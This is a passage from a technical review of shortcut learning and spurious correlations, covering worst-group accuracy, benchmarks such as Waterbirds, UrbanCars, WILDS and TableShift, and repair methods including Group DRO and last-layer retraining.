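| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 1,521 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

The average for Waterbirds weights each group by its share of the training set, so it estimates accuracy on new pictures with the same mix. All three networks were at least 99.9% accurate on their worst group in the training data. They had memorised the rare cases without learning a rule that worked on new ones, as the theory of overparameterised models would predict. CelebA's smallest group is about 25 times as large as the smallest in Waterbirds, yet worst-group accuracy is lower on CelebA. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but more than a thousand examples of CelebA's smallest group were not enough for the network to learn a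 rule that worked on new cases.

Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on the training settings. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training on Waterbirds after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. With a strong penalty on large weights, average accuracy was 95.7% and worst-group accuracy was 21.3%. Worst-group accuracy under "average training" can therefore range from 7% to 60% on the same dataset, which matters when it is the baseline for a repair method. The 6.7% after one pass fits the theory of statistical skew, in which the model relies mainly on the shortcut early in training.

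On Colored MNIST, a network trained to minimise average error had 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, where random guessing would give 50%. A rule that used only colour would have scored 85% and 10%. Arjovsky and colleagues also trained a network on grey versions of the same digits, and it scored 73.0% in the test, close to the ceiling of 75%. The network could therefore learn the shapes, and its low test accuracy on the coloured digits came from relying on colour.

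In UrbanCars, two misleading cues together lowered accuracy by much more than the sum of their separate effects. A network from average training was 97.6% accurate on pictures with the same mix as the training set. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower where only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower where only the object was, and 69.2 points lower, or about 28%, where both were. The separate drops add up to only 26.5 points, so a tester who reversed one cue at a time would have missed most of the problem. A likely explanation is that the shape of the car usually outweighs one misleading cue but not two.

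### Whether larger models avoid the problem

The networks in those experiments were small by current standards. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 publicly available vision-language models, which developers train on pictures and captions from the web. The models had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the 24 datasets used to train them had 13 million to 12.8 billion examples each.

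A vision-language model can classify a picture without further training. It converts the picture and several descriptions, such as "a photo of a sedan car" and "a photo of a truck car", into lists of numbers and chooses the description whose list is most similar to the picture's. Sarridis and colleagues used all the models in this way, so none trained on the planted correlation in UrbanCars. Any association between trucks and forest roads came from the models' training data. The test pictures still separate the cues cleanly, but the cause of a failure is less certain than when researchers also control the training set.

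The study compares the models on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, and on the worst groups of CelebA and UrbanCars. It first reports Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree. A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they tend neither to agree nor to be reversed.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
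|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per picture | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet, but size was almost unrelated to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. ImageNet accuracy was also only weakly correlated with worst-group accuracy (0.27). Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

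The exact correlation depends on the descriptions. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 other templates, the correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak. The correlation for the amount of data was 0.49.

Larger models often also have more training data or finer patches, so these raw correlations don't isolate the effect of size. The study identifies 11 sets of models that differ only in size and compares every smaller model in a set with every larger one, which gives 26 pairs. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of the 26 pairs, by 2.6 points on average. In the worst group of CelebA, it did worse in 16 pairs, with an average change of −0.6 points. In the worst group of UrbanCars, it did better in 12 pairs, worse in 13 and the same in one, with an average change of −4.2 points.

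That average is weak evidence that size hurts performance. The changes on UrbanCars range from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35, with a standard deviation of about 24. The mean of −4.2 would be within one standard error of zero even if the 26 pairs were independent, which they are not, because many share a model. The loss is also concentrated in the nine pairs from two related model families, SigLIP and SigLIP2, where the larger model lost about 15 points on average. In the other 17 pairs, the larger model gained about 1.5 points on average. The matched comparisons do support the conclusion that a larger model cannot be relied on to do better.

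Results for separate groups of pictures suggest why. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 where the background and the object both matched the car, 0.49 where only the background was misleading, 0.25 where only the object was misleading, and 0.16 where both were misleading. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at using context, which helps when the context fits the car. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.61 in all four groups.

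The study's largest figure is for curation, the selection of better training examples. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% in their worst UrbanCars group, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, an unfiltered set of similar size, averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point gap to curation alone, but the two averages cover different models, so the comparison isn't matched. Other pairs in the same table don't show such a gain. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0%, although the DataComp-1B models did much better on ImageNet. Models trained on MetaCLIP-400M, which is curated, averaged 47.5%, compared with 60.3% for the loosely filtered LAION-400M. In seven sets of models that differ in their training data, the study also reports that larger and curated datasets tend to do better. Some kinds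 of curation may well help a lot, but the 25-point gap comes from the most favourable comparison and isn't typical.

Many of these models cut each picture into square patches before processing it, and the size of the patches had a more consistent effect. Increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars in six of seven matched pairs, and by 6.8 points on average. On CelebA the same change raised it by 1.6 points on average, so the best patch size seems to depend on the kind of picture.

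### Agents that choose a tool because of a cue

A shortcut can also affect an intermediate step towards an answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained an agent (a language model that can use tools) on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running Python code is useful. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, and rewarded the agent only for a correct final answer.

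Researchers planted a cue in an agent's training data by adding the same text to every factual question. One such cue was a made-up source tag that looked like an entry in a web index. They then gave the agent each mathematics problem twice, with and without the tag. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems not used in training, the tag raised the rate of web searches from 0.9% to 40.1%. For an agent trained without the cue, the rate rose by only 1.4 percentage points. The first agent's accuracy was 84.4% without the tag and 83.0% with it, so a tester who looked only at final answers would hardly have noticed the change in searching.

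Yang and colleagues also varied the strength of the correlation, this time using an instruction to put the final answer between special tags as the cue. The table gives the increase in unnecessary searches, in percentage points, when a mathematics problem came with this instruction.

| Share of cued training questions that went with search | Increase on DeepMath | Increase on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
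| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect almost disappears between 80% and 70%, which suggests a threshold. But the table reports one training run for each strength, and the threshold could differ for another cue or a longer run.

In the reverse experiment, every mathematics problem in training came with a cue that suggests programming, such as the header of a Python notebook. Adding these cues to factual questions then caused little or no extra use of Python. Yang and colleagues think this is because the agent never got better at the mathematics. Its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50% during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. When they swapped the cues, search-related cues on mathematics problems still had no clear effect, and programming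 cues on factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points. They suggest that a shortcut forms only when the agent has learned to use the tool well, and that it is stronger when the cue's meaning fits the tool.

If that is right, an agent may become more prone to such shortcuts as it becomes more capable. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model with 7 billion parameters, 30 training steps and two tasks that differ in other ways besides how well the agent learned them.

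### Cues that nobody planted

Experiments with planted correlations cannot measure how often misleading correlations arise in practice, because the experimenter chooses both the cue and its strength. For example, the 95% correlation in UrbanCars follows the figure used in Waterbirds rather than a count of cars on real streets. Searches of existing datasets show at least that such cues occur naturally and that models use them.

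In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search for surface patterns that go with particular labels in text classification data. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests then keep only the patterns that go with a particular label in each of two separate parts of the data. For MultiNLI, this reduced 625 candidates to 10.

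A trained classifier may not use a correlation found in the data, so Ravuru and Srivastava next edit the input to test whether it does. One language model removes the pattern from a text while keeping the meaning that determines the label, and another checks the edit. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably, they count the pattern as a confirmed cue. This method changes only the input, whereas experiments with Waterbirds and UrbanCars also control the training data.

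They trained BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from the late 2010s, on MultiNLI and then tested both. The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The strongest was an overlap of more than two words between the sentences, which made both models more likely to predict that the second followed from the first. Removing the overlap lowered the probability of that answer by 15 percentage points on average. Removing negation words lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points.

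One pattern, which combines words such as "always" in the first sentence with words such as "never" in the second, had the strongest correlation with its label but failed the test on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as a sign that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. But removing the pattern still changed the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as removing some of the confirmed cues. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few cases to confirm it.

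Film reviews served as a check on the method. Words such as "superb" and "terrible" correlate strongly with a review's verdict, but the test confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could examine across two datasets. The edits preserved each review's overall sentiment and hardly changed the classifier's prediction, so the classifier apparently did not depend on any particular set of words.

The results are harder to interpret for online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The test confirmed all ten patterns for both models. BERT's probability of "toxic" fell by 48.5 points when the edits removed racial or ethnic terms, and by 66.8 points when they removed insults such as "idiot". An insult is reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic, so the test can show that a classifier uses a pattern but not that it is wrong to do so. The edits also removed several patterns at once where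 they occurred together, so each figure is an upper limit on the effect of a single pattern.

RoBERTa's stronger pretraining, the general training before a specific task, helped it avoid some shortcuts but not others. On a test in which overlapping words are misleading, it scored about 74%, compared with 52% for BERT. On the toxic comments, its worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT.

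UNMASK can find only patterns that fit a short true-or-false test, so it misses cues such as topic and style. Sentence structure is another cue that a list of suspicious words would not reveal. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) concerns spurious correlations in language models between syntax and domain (the subject area of a text). For example, if most geography questions in a training set had the same grammatical form, a model could treat that form as a sign of geography whatever the words meant.

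Li and colleagues found a naturally occurring shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76.1% accuracy over all classes. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation picture, overall accuracy fell to 49.4%, while accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points.

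In the same test, a wide range of other models lost 10.7 points on average, and the largest lost only about 3 to 5. But the watermark still made every model more likely to answer "carton", including CLIP models that had never trained on ImageNet. LAION, a web collection used to train some of those models, also contains many watermarked pictures of cartons.

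## Experiments that change the training to protect small groups

Training to minimise average loss weights each group by its size, so the obvious way to reduce a group's high error is to give that group more weight. Researchers have tested this and several alternatives on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In CivilComments, the model has to recognise toxic online comments, and mentions of a religion, race or gender are a misleading cue.

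Some repairs need a group label on every training case, while others need labels only in the validation set, a smaller set of held-out cases that the developer uses to compare settings and decide when to stop training. None of the four main repairs requires group labels for new cases once the model is in use.

### Balancing the groups

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of balancing a training set. Subsampling discards cases from the larger groups until every group is the same size as the smallest. Reweighting keeps all the cases but draws them with unequal probabilities, so that each group supplies the same share of the training batches on average. Both methods need a group label for every training case. A developer without group labels can still balance the classes, for example by using equal numbers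 of waterbirds and landbirds.

The smallest group in Waterbirds has 56 pictures, so subsampling leaves 224 of the 4,795. Subsampling still reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 87.6% for reweighting and 85.5% for average training. On CelebA, the figures were 85.6%, 84.3% and 79.7%.

These figures for average training are far above the 60.0% and 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for the same datasets. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of average training fell by a mean of 15.6 points across four datasets. Careful tuning with group labels therefore improves worst-group accuracy on its own, and a new method can look much better than it is when compared with a poorly tuned baseline.

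Subsampling was also less sensitive to the training settings. With only a weak penalty on large weights and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling and by 12 for reweighting. This agrees with the theory for linear models, in which reweighting has no effect once the model can fit every case, but removing cases can change the result. Reweighting seems to work mainly when training stops early, and it then resembles subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues estimate that their best reweighted model for CelebA had been trained on only 44% of the majority pictures when training stopped.

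*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a max-margin classifier, discarding data until all groups are the same size can lower worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, which means that extreme values are fairly common. A max-margin boundary depends only on the cases closest to it. A large group with heavy tails tends to have more cases far from its centre, and these push the boundary towards the small group.

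Discarding data hurts a model that still has a lot to learn from it. On MultiNLI, subsampling kept about 4% of the sentence pairs and reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, only slightly above the 67.6% from average training. Idrissi and colleagues suggest the gain was small because negation words occur in only about 7% of the pairs, so the model needs many other cues to do well.

### Group DRO

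Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, the chosen rule is

f̂ = argmin over f of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), with the sum over the n_g training cases in group g

Training always on whichever group is currently worst tends to be unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and changes the weights gradually. At each step it calculates the loss on a few cases, multiplies the weight of their group by an amount that depends on that loss, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1:

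q_g ← q_g × exp(η × loss in group g), then q_g ← q_g / (sum of all the weights)

The algorithm then takes an ordinary gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's weight. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size η is 0.1. One update changes the weights to 0.475 and 0.525. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates would change them to 0.27 and 0.73. Once the losses are equal, the weights stop changing.

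Group DRO needs a group label for every training case and for the validation cases used to choose its settings. Its success depends on regularisation, which stops the model from fitting the training data perfectly. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new cases in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

| How training was limited | Waterbirds, average training | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, average training | CelebA, Group DRO |
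|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, perfect fit | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

A network that fits every training case has almost no loss in any group, so Group DRO has almost no worst-group loss left to reduce. When the network can't fit every case, minimising the average loss leaves the small groups with higher error rates, and Group DRO prevents this.

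Small groups also have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss to give small groups more weight in training, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

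Fixed group weights cannot always replace Group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues proved that equivalent weights exist when the loss is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but gave a counterexample for non-convex losses, which neural networks have. In their experiments, giving every group the same total weight came close to Group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) but did much worse on MultiNLI (64.8% against 77.7%), where it overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

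### Just Train Twice

Labelling the group of every training case is expensive, especially when the group depends on what a text mentions. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a first model's mistakes instead of these labels. The developer runs average training on the first model for a limited time and collects the training cases it gets wrong. The developer then trains a new model on all the data, repeating each of those cases a fixed number of times, such as 50. The idea is that a model stopped early relies on the shortcut, so its errors are mostly cases where the shortcut fails.

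On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. This group made up 19.1% of the model's errors, compared with 1.2% of the training set. Replacing each error with a random picture from the same group lowered the final worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the method seems to work by changing each group's share of the training data rather than by finding especially informative pictures.

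Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across four datasets, it closed 75% of the gap between training on average loss and Group DRO. It needs no group labels for training, but it does need them in the validation set to choose settings. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was still 86.9% with only 119 labelled validation images, but fell to 76.0% with half as many.

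Idrissi and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. With equal tuning for both methods, Just Train Twice scored 85.6% on Waterbirds and average training scored 85.5%. Their mean scores across the four datasets were 74.1% and 73.5%. Most of the advantage in the original comparison may have come from a weaker baseline, although Just Train Twice still beat average training by 6.5 points on CivilComments.

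### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network's last layer computes a score for each class by multiplying each feature (a number in the network's internal representation) by a weight and adding up the results. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested whether the errors caused by shortcuts come from the features or from these final weights.

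In deep feature reweighting, the developer first trains a network to minimise average loss on the full training set. The developer then replaces the last layer, keeping the rest of the network fixed, and fits the new layer on a small set in which all groups are equally large. In the main experiments, this set came from the validation data. The method needs no group labels for the training data, but it uses the validation group labels to fit the model as well as to choose a setting.

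The table gives worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues measured or collected from earlier papers. The subsampling result for CivilComments comes from Idrissi and colleagues. Because the studies tuned their models differently, gaps of a point or two mean little.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
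| Average training | None | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Subsampling | Every case | To choose settings | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Every case | To choose settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Just Train Twice | None | To choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | None | To fit the last layer and choose a setting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

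Last-layer retraining cannot create new features, so its success means that average training had already produced features that identify the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every picture. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 94%, almost as high as the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network could therefore recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

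Those networks had been pretrained on ImageNet and could have learned about birds from it. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The easy half showed a digit, and the harder half showed another digit, a garment, or a car or truck. The harder half always indicated the correct class. When the easy half also did so in 95% or 99% of training pictures, training a new last layer could recover the harder cue almost perfectly. When the easy half did so in 100% of them, this still worked for digits and garments, but much less well for cars and trucks. The networks of Shah and colleagues may therefore have represented the complex cues that they did not use in their predictions, but a perfect shortcut can prevent a network from learning a difficult cue well.

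Retraining only the last layer also has limits in large image models. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture, and when texture and shape conflict, a standard network follows the shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when the whole network was trained on such images.

### Which kinds of shift the repairs help with

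Most early tests used datasets with a strong misleading correlation. *Change is Hard* (Yang and colleagues) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays, training more than 10,000 models. It classified each dataset by its main problem: a spurious correlation, a rare class, a rare attribute or an attribute that never appears in training. In the main comparison, the algorithms had no group labels, so methods designed to balance groups balanced classes instead.

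The algorithms consistently improved worst-group accuracy for spurious correlations and rare classes. They made little difference for rare attributes, and often did slightly worse than average training for unseen attributes. Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, but lowered it from 27.7% to 26.3% on Living17, where the test set contains unseen kinds of animal. Mean worst-group accuracy over all 12 datasets was 59.9% for average training, 60.1% for Just Train Twice, 64.5% for Group DRO and 66.2% for last-layer retraining.

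Yang and colleagues then balanced the data either when learning the features or when fitting the last layer. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to average training.

| Main problem in the data | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Rare class | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Rare attribute | +1.1 | 0.0 |
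| Unseen attribute | −0.4 | −0.4 |

This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation only for some kinds of shift. The network has useful features but weights them badly when there is a spurious correlation or a rare class. If an attribute is rare, the features themselves are not good enough, as one would expect of a model trained on only a few night pictures.

Across the trained models, higher worst-group accuracy was also associated with lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are right, and worst-case precision is its lowest value. For example, if a model flags 100 patients and 60 of them are ill, its precision is 60%. A repaired model might find 85 of the ill patients by flagging 255 people, and its precision would be 33%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm false alarms and missed illnesses do, which worst-group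 accuracy does not measure.

Yang and colleagues got more encouraging results when choosing settings without group labels. They selected models by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class the model predicts worst, which requires no labels beyond the true outcomes. Across six datasets, the selected models' worst-group accuracy averaged 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 15.0 points below when selecting by overall accuracy. The method takes almost no extra effort to adopt, though the shortfall on CelebA was 5.0 points.

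### Benchmarks that disagree

Different datasets often favour different methods, which makes it hard for a developer to choose a method from its results on standard tests. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found this in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* by comparing the rankings of methods in Yang and colleagues' published results. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs with 60 classes in various settings. Scores on these two datasets were negatively correlated.

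Bell and colleagues proposed three tests of whether a dataset is a valid benchmark for spurious correlations. Average training should produce unequal accuracy across groups, different methods should get different scores, and datasets with similar difficulty should rank the methods similarly. They measure how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation with

K = log [ P(worst-group outcomes under a reweighted model) / P(worst-group outcomes under average training) ]

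A high K means that a model trained to rely less on the shortcut explains the worst group's test cases much better than an ordinary model does. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting made the predictions worse. ImageNetBG, a benchmark for reliance on backgrounds, failed all three tests, and MultiNLI failed the third. Bell and colleagues advise developers to measure K on their own data and choose a method that did well on a benchmark with a similar K.

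The reversal on NICO++ is partly a real difference between problems and partly noise. In Yang and colleagues' comparison without group labels, last-layer retraining had the highest score on NICO++, at 38.0%, so the ranking depends on which labels the methods may use. Several other methods scored exactly 33.3% or 25.0% there in all three runs, which suggests the worst group contains so few test pictures that a single one could move a method several places in the ranking.

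### Scarce validation cases and corrections based on explanations

Published tests often use validation sets with plenty of minority cases, which developers may not have. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared image-correction methods under harder conditions, using small datasets with a very strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation data.

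The validation set had too few minority cases to be reliable for choosing models and settings. For example, suppose one model is right on 60% of a minority group and another on 80%, and the developer tests each on five independent cases. The worse model will score at least as well as the better one about 36% of the time.

Delzer and Bender tested Group DRO, last-layer retraining and three methods that use explanations of a model's predictions. Two of these three find a direction in the network's features that corresponds to the misleading cue, then either remove that direction or penalise the model's sensitivity to it. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation, changes a picture just enough to flip the model's answer and adds the altered picture to the training data. For example, if adding a watermark changes the answer, training on the altered pictures can teach the model that the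 watermark is irrelevant.

The explanation-based methods generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It was also the only one of the five that needed no group labels. For the other four, Delzer and Bender tried both true labels and labels from SpRAy, a tool that clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. SpRAy had trouble with complex cues and very small groups.

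The comparison is not fully independent, because Bender was the lead author of the paper that introduced counterfactual knowledge distillation. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to a model that was already biased, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training. Counterfactual knowledge distillation needs correct labels for the altered pictures, so it still depends on someone or something that can tell a relevant change from an irrelevant one.

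### Recent methods without group labels

Researchers have also recently looked for better signs that a case belongs to a small group. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, starts from the idea that a network classifies most cases by a shared rule and memorises the rest, and that memorised answers are fragile. When Kumar blurred each Waterbirds training picture, the fully trained network changed its answer for about 70% of the pictures in the two minority groups, and for 7.3% and 3.5% in the two majority groups.

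Kumar then split each class into pictures with stable and unstable answers, and retrained with equal weight on the four resulting sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used the true group labels. The method therefore achieved most of the improvement that true labels give, even though only 169 of the 462 flagged pictures came from a minority group. But Kumar ran the experiment only once, on one dataset, and did not test other amounts of blur or compare the method directly with rival methods. Idrissi and colleagues' average training, tuned with group-labelled validation data, reached 85.5% on the same dataset.

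*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) builds the inferred groups into the model. Its neural classification tree sends the training cases it classifies correctly to an "easy" branch and the rest to a "hard" branch, and can repeat the split. For a new case, the output shows the predicted class and the branch, so a user can see whether the model treats the case as an exception. The hard branches received 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men. In a skin-lesion dataset where a coloured patch is the misleading cue, they received only 47% of benign lesions without the patch.

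Garg and colleagues also derive how many of an early model's errors should come from minority groups. If the shortcut matches the outcome in a share ρ of cases and the model follows the shortcut in all but a share ε, the minority's share of the errors is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this share is 72%. Liu and colleagues' figures for Waterbirds imply only about 45%. About half of their first model's errors were on waterbirds on water, where the background matches the correct class. The model probably made these errors because waterbirds are the rarer class. Errors therefore identify difficult cases in general, not just those with a misleading cue.

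Similar ideas now apply to tables of data. A tabular foundation model, such as TabPFN, first learns from many datasets, then predicts new rows by comparing them with labelled example rows. Its probability for a class is the total attention, or weight, that it gives to examples of that class. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* reports that, in a simulation with two large and two small groups, the model gave only 23% of its attention to examples from the same group when predicting a typical row from a small group.

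The paper's method clusters the model's internal representations within each class and treats the clusters as groups for Group DRO. It changes only 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the total), which control how the model distributes attention. In the simulation, this raised attention to a small group's own examples to 56%. On five real datasets, it raised average worst-group accuracy from 47.94% to 72.57%, compared with 48.00% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the gain may come from correcting for rare outcomes, which the older methods also handle well.

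The gains were smaller on ACS Income, a US census dataset. Averaged over three states, worst-group accuracy rose from 66.80% to 71.06%, but in Massachusetts it fell from 77.02% to 70.93%. The unadapted model already did fairly well there, so the repair could do more harm. A developer without group labels could not directly detect such a fall.

### Whether better training can replace better data

The best evidence that retraining the last layer can work as well as rebalancing the whole training set comes from Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a balanced version of the dataset, and its worst-group accuracy was 91.9%. A network trained to minimise average loss on the unbalanced version reached 92.9% after they retrained its last layer. Idrissi and colleagues question the usual advice to "just collect more data", because discarding most of the data often improved worst-group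 accuracy.

However, last-layer retraining still depends on better data, because it uses a small balanced set. To build that set, a developer has to find cases in which the shortcut fails, and Liu and colleagues note that this requires already knowing about the shortcut. Methods that infer the groups avoid this requirement, but there is less evidence for them, and they can make a model worse without anyone noticing.

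Yang and colleagues found that changes in training also do little for groups that are rare or absent in the training data. In the same study, pretraining on larger and more varied image collections consistently improved worst-group accuracy, although the mixed results for web-trained models suggest that size alone does not guarantee an improvement.

Changing the training is therefore a good substitute for a balanced training set when the main problem is a known spurious correlation and the network has already learned the stable cue. When the problem is that a group has too few cases, collecting more of them works better. Developers still need some labelled cases from the small groups to check whether a change in training worked.

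## Benchmarks built from real differences between places and populations

Experiments with planted correlations show that models take shortcuts, but the experimenter decides how strong each correlation is. Researchers measure how much accuracy models lose under differences that occur in practice by dividing existing data along a boundary such as region, hospital, year or income. They train a model on one side, then test it on the other side and on held-out cases from the training side. The difference between the two test scores is the shift gap.

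### WILDS and the satellite-image task

Koh and colleagues assembled WILDS, a collection of ten such datasets. In one, a model has to recognise tumour tissue on slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. In another, it has to identify which of 182 animal species appears in each photograph from wildlife cameras at new sites.

The satellite-image task, which is to classify how people use the land or building in a picture, combines two kinds of split. The training pictures come from before a certain year and the test pictures from after it. Both sets include every region of the world, and the aim is to do well in all of them. A standard network did worst in Africa, where it was right on only about 32% of the test pictures.

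These errors occur on real pictures, but their cause is unclear. The training set may contain too few African pictures, or African buildings may look different from others with the same use. The mix of land uses may also differ, or the landscape may have changed more between the two periods. An experimenter can change the background in Waterbirds and leave the bird alone, but these data contain only the combinations that occurred, and several things change at once between regions. Adding African pictures to the training set would test whether scarcity matters, but it would not separate the other explanations. Researchers face the same difficulty when they test a medical model at a second hospital.

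The size of the gaps in WILDS is also weak evidence of how common such failures are. Koh and colleagues kept only datasets with a substantial drop in performance, and left out others they had considered because the drop was not appreciable.

### TableShift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks that use tabular data. The table shows how accuracy changed on eight of these tasks, using whichever of two standard models built from decision trees did better on validation data.

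| What the model predicts | What separates training from test cases | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a pupil gets the next question right | School | −34.5 |
| Repayment of a credit line secured on a home | Estimated risk level | −22.6 |
| Public health insurance among people on low incomes | Disability status | −14.5 |
| Death in hospital of an intensive-care patient | Type of insurance | −6.3 |
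| High levels of lead in a child's blood | Household poverty | −5.1 |
| Diabetes | Race | −4.5 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region of the US | −2.6 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region of the US | −1.3 |

As with WILDS, the tasks are in the collection because they show a gap. Gardner and colleagues required a statistically significant one.

The gap was larger where the outcome's frequency changed more (a correlation of 0.71), and the four tasks with the largest changes in frequency also had the four largest gaps. This is partly because of how accuracy is calculated. Suppose a model recognises 95% of the people who will repay a loan and 50% of those who won't. Its accuracy is 90.5% where nine borrowers in ten repay and 72.5% where half do. That is a gap of 18 points, although the model's recognition rate for each kind of borrower is the same in both populations.

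None of the 19 methods consistently beat the standard tree models, and none eliminated the gap between accuracy on the training population and accuracy on the new one. Methods designed for robustness, including Group DRO, tended to have smaller gaps, but Gardner and colleagues found that this was because they were less accurate on the training population. A smaller gap therefore indicates a better model only if accuracy on the new population is at least as high.

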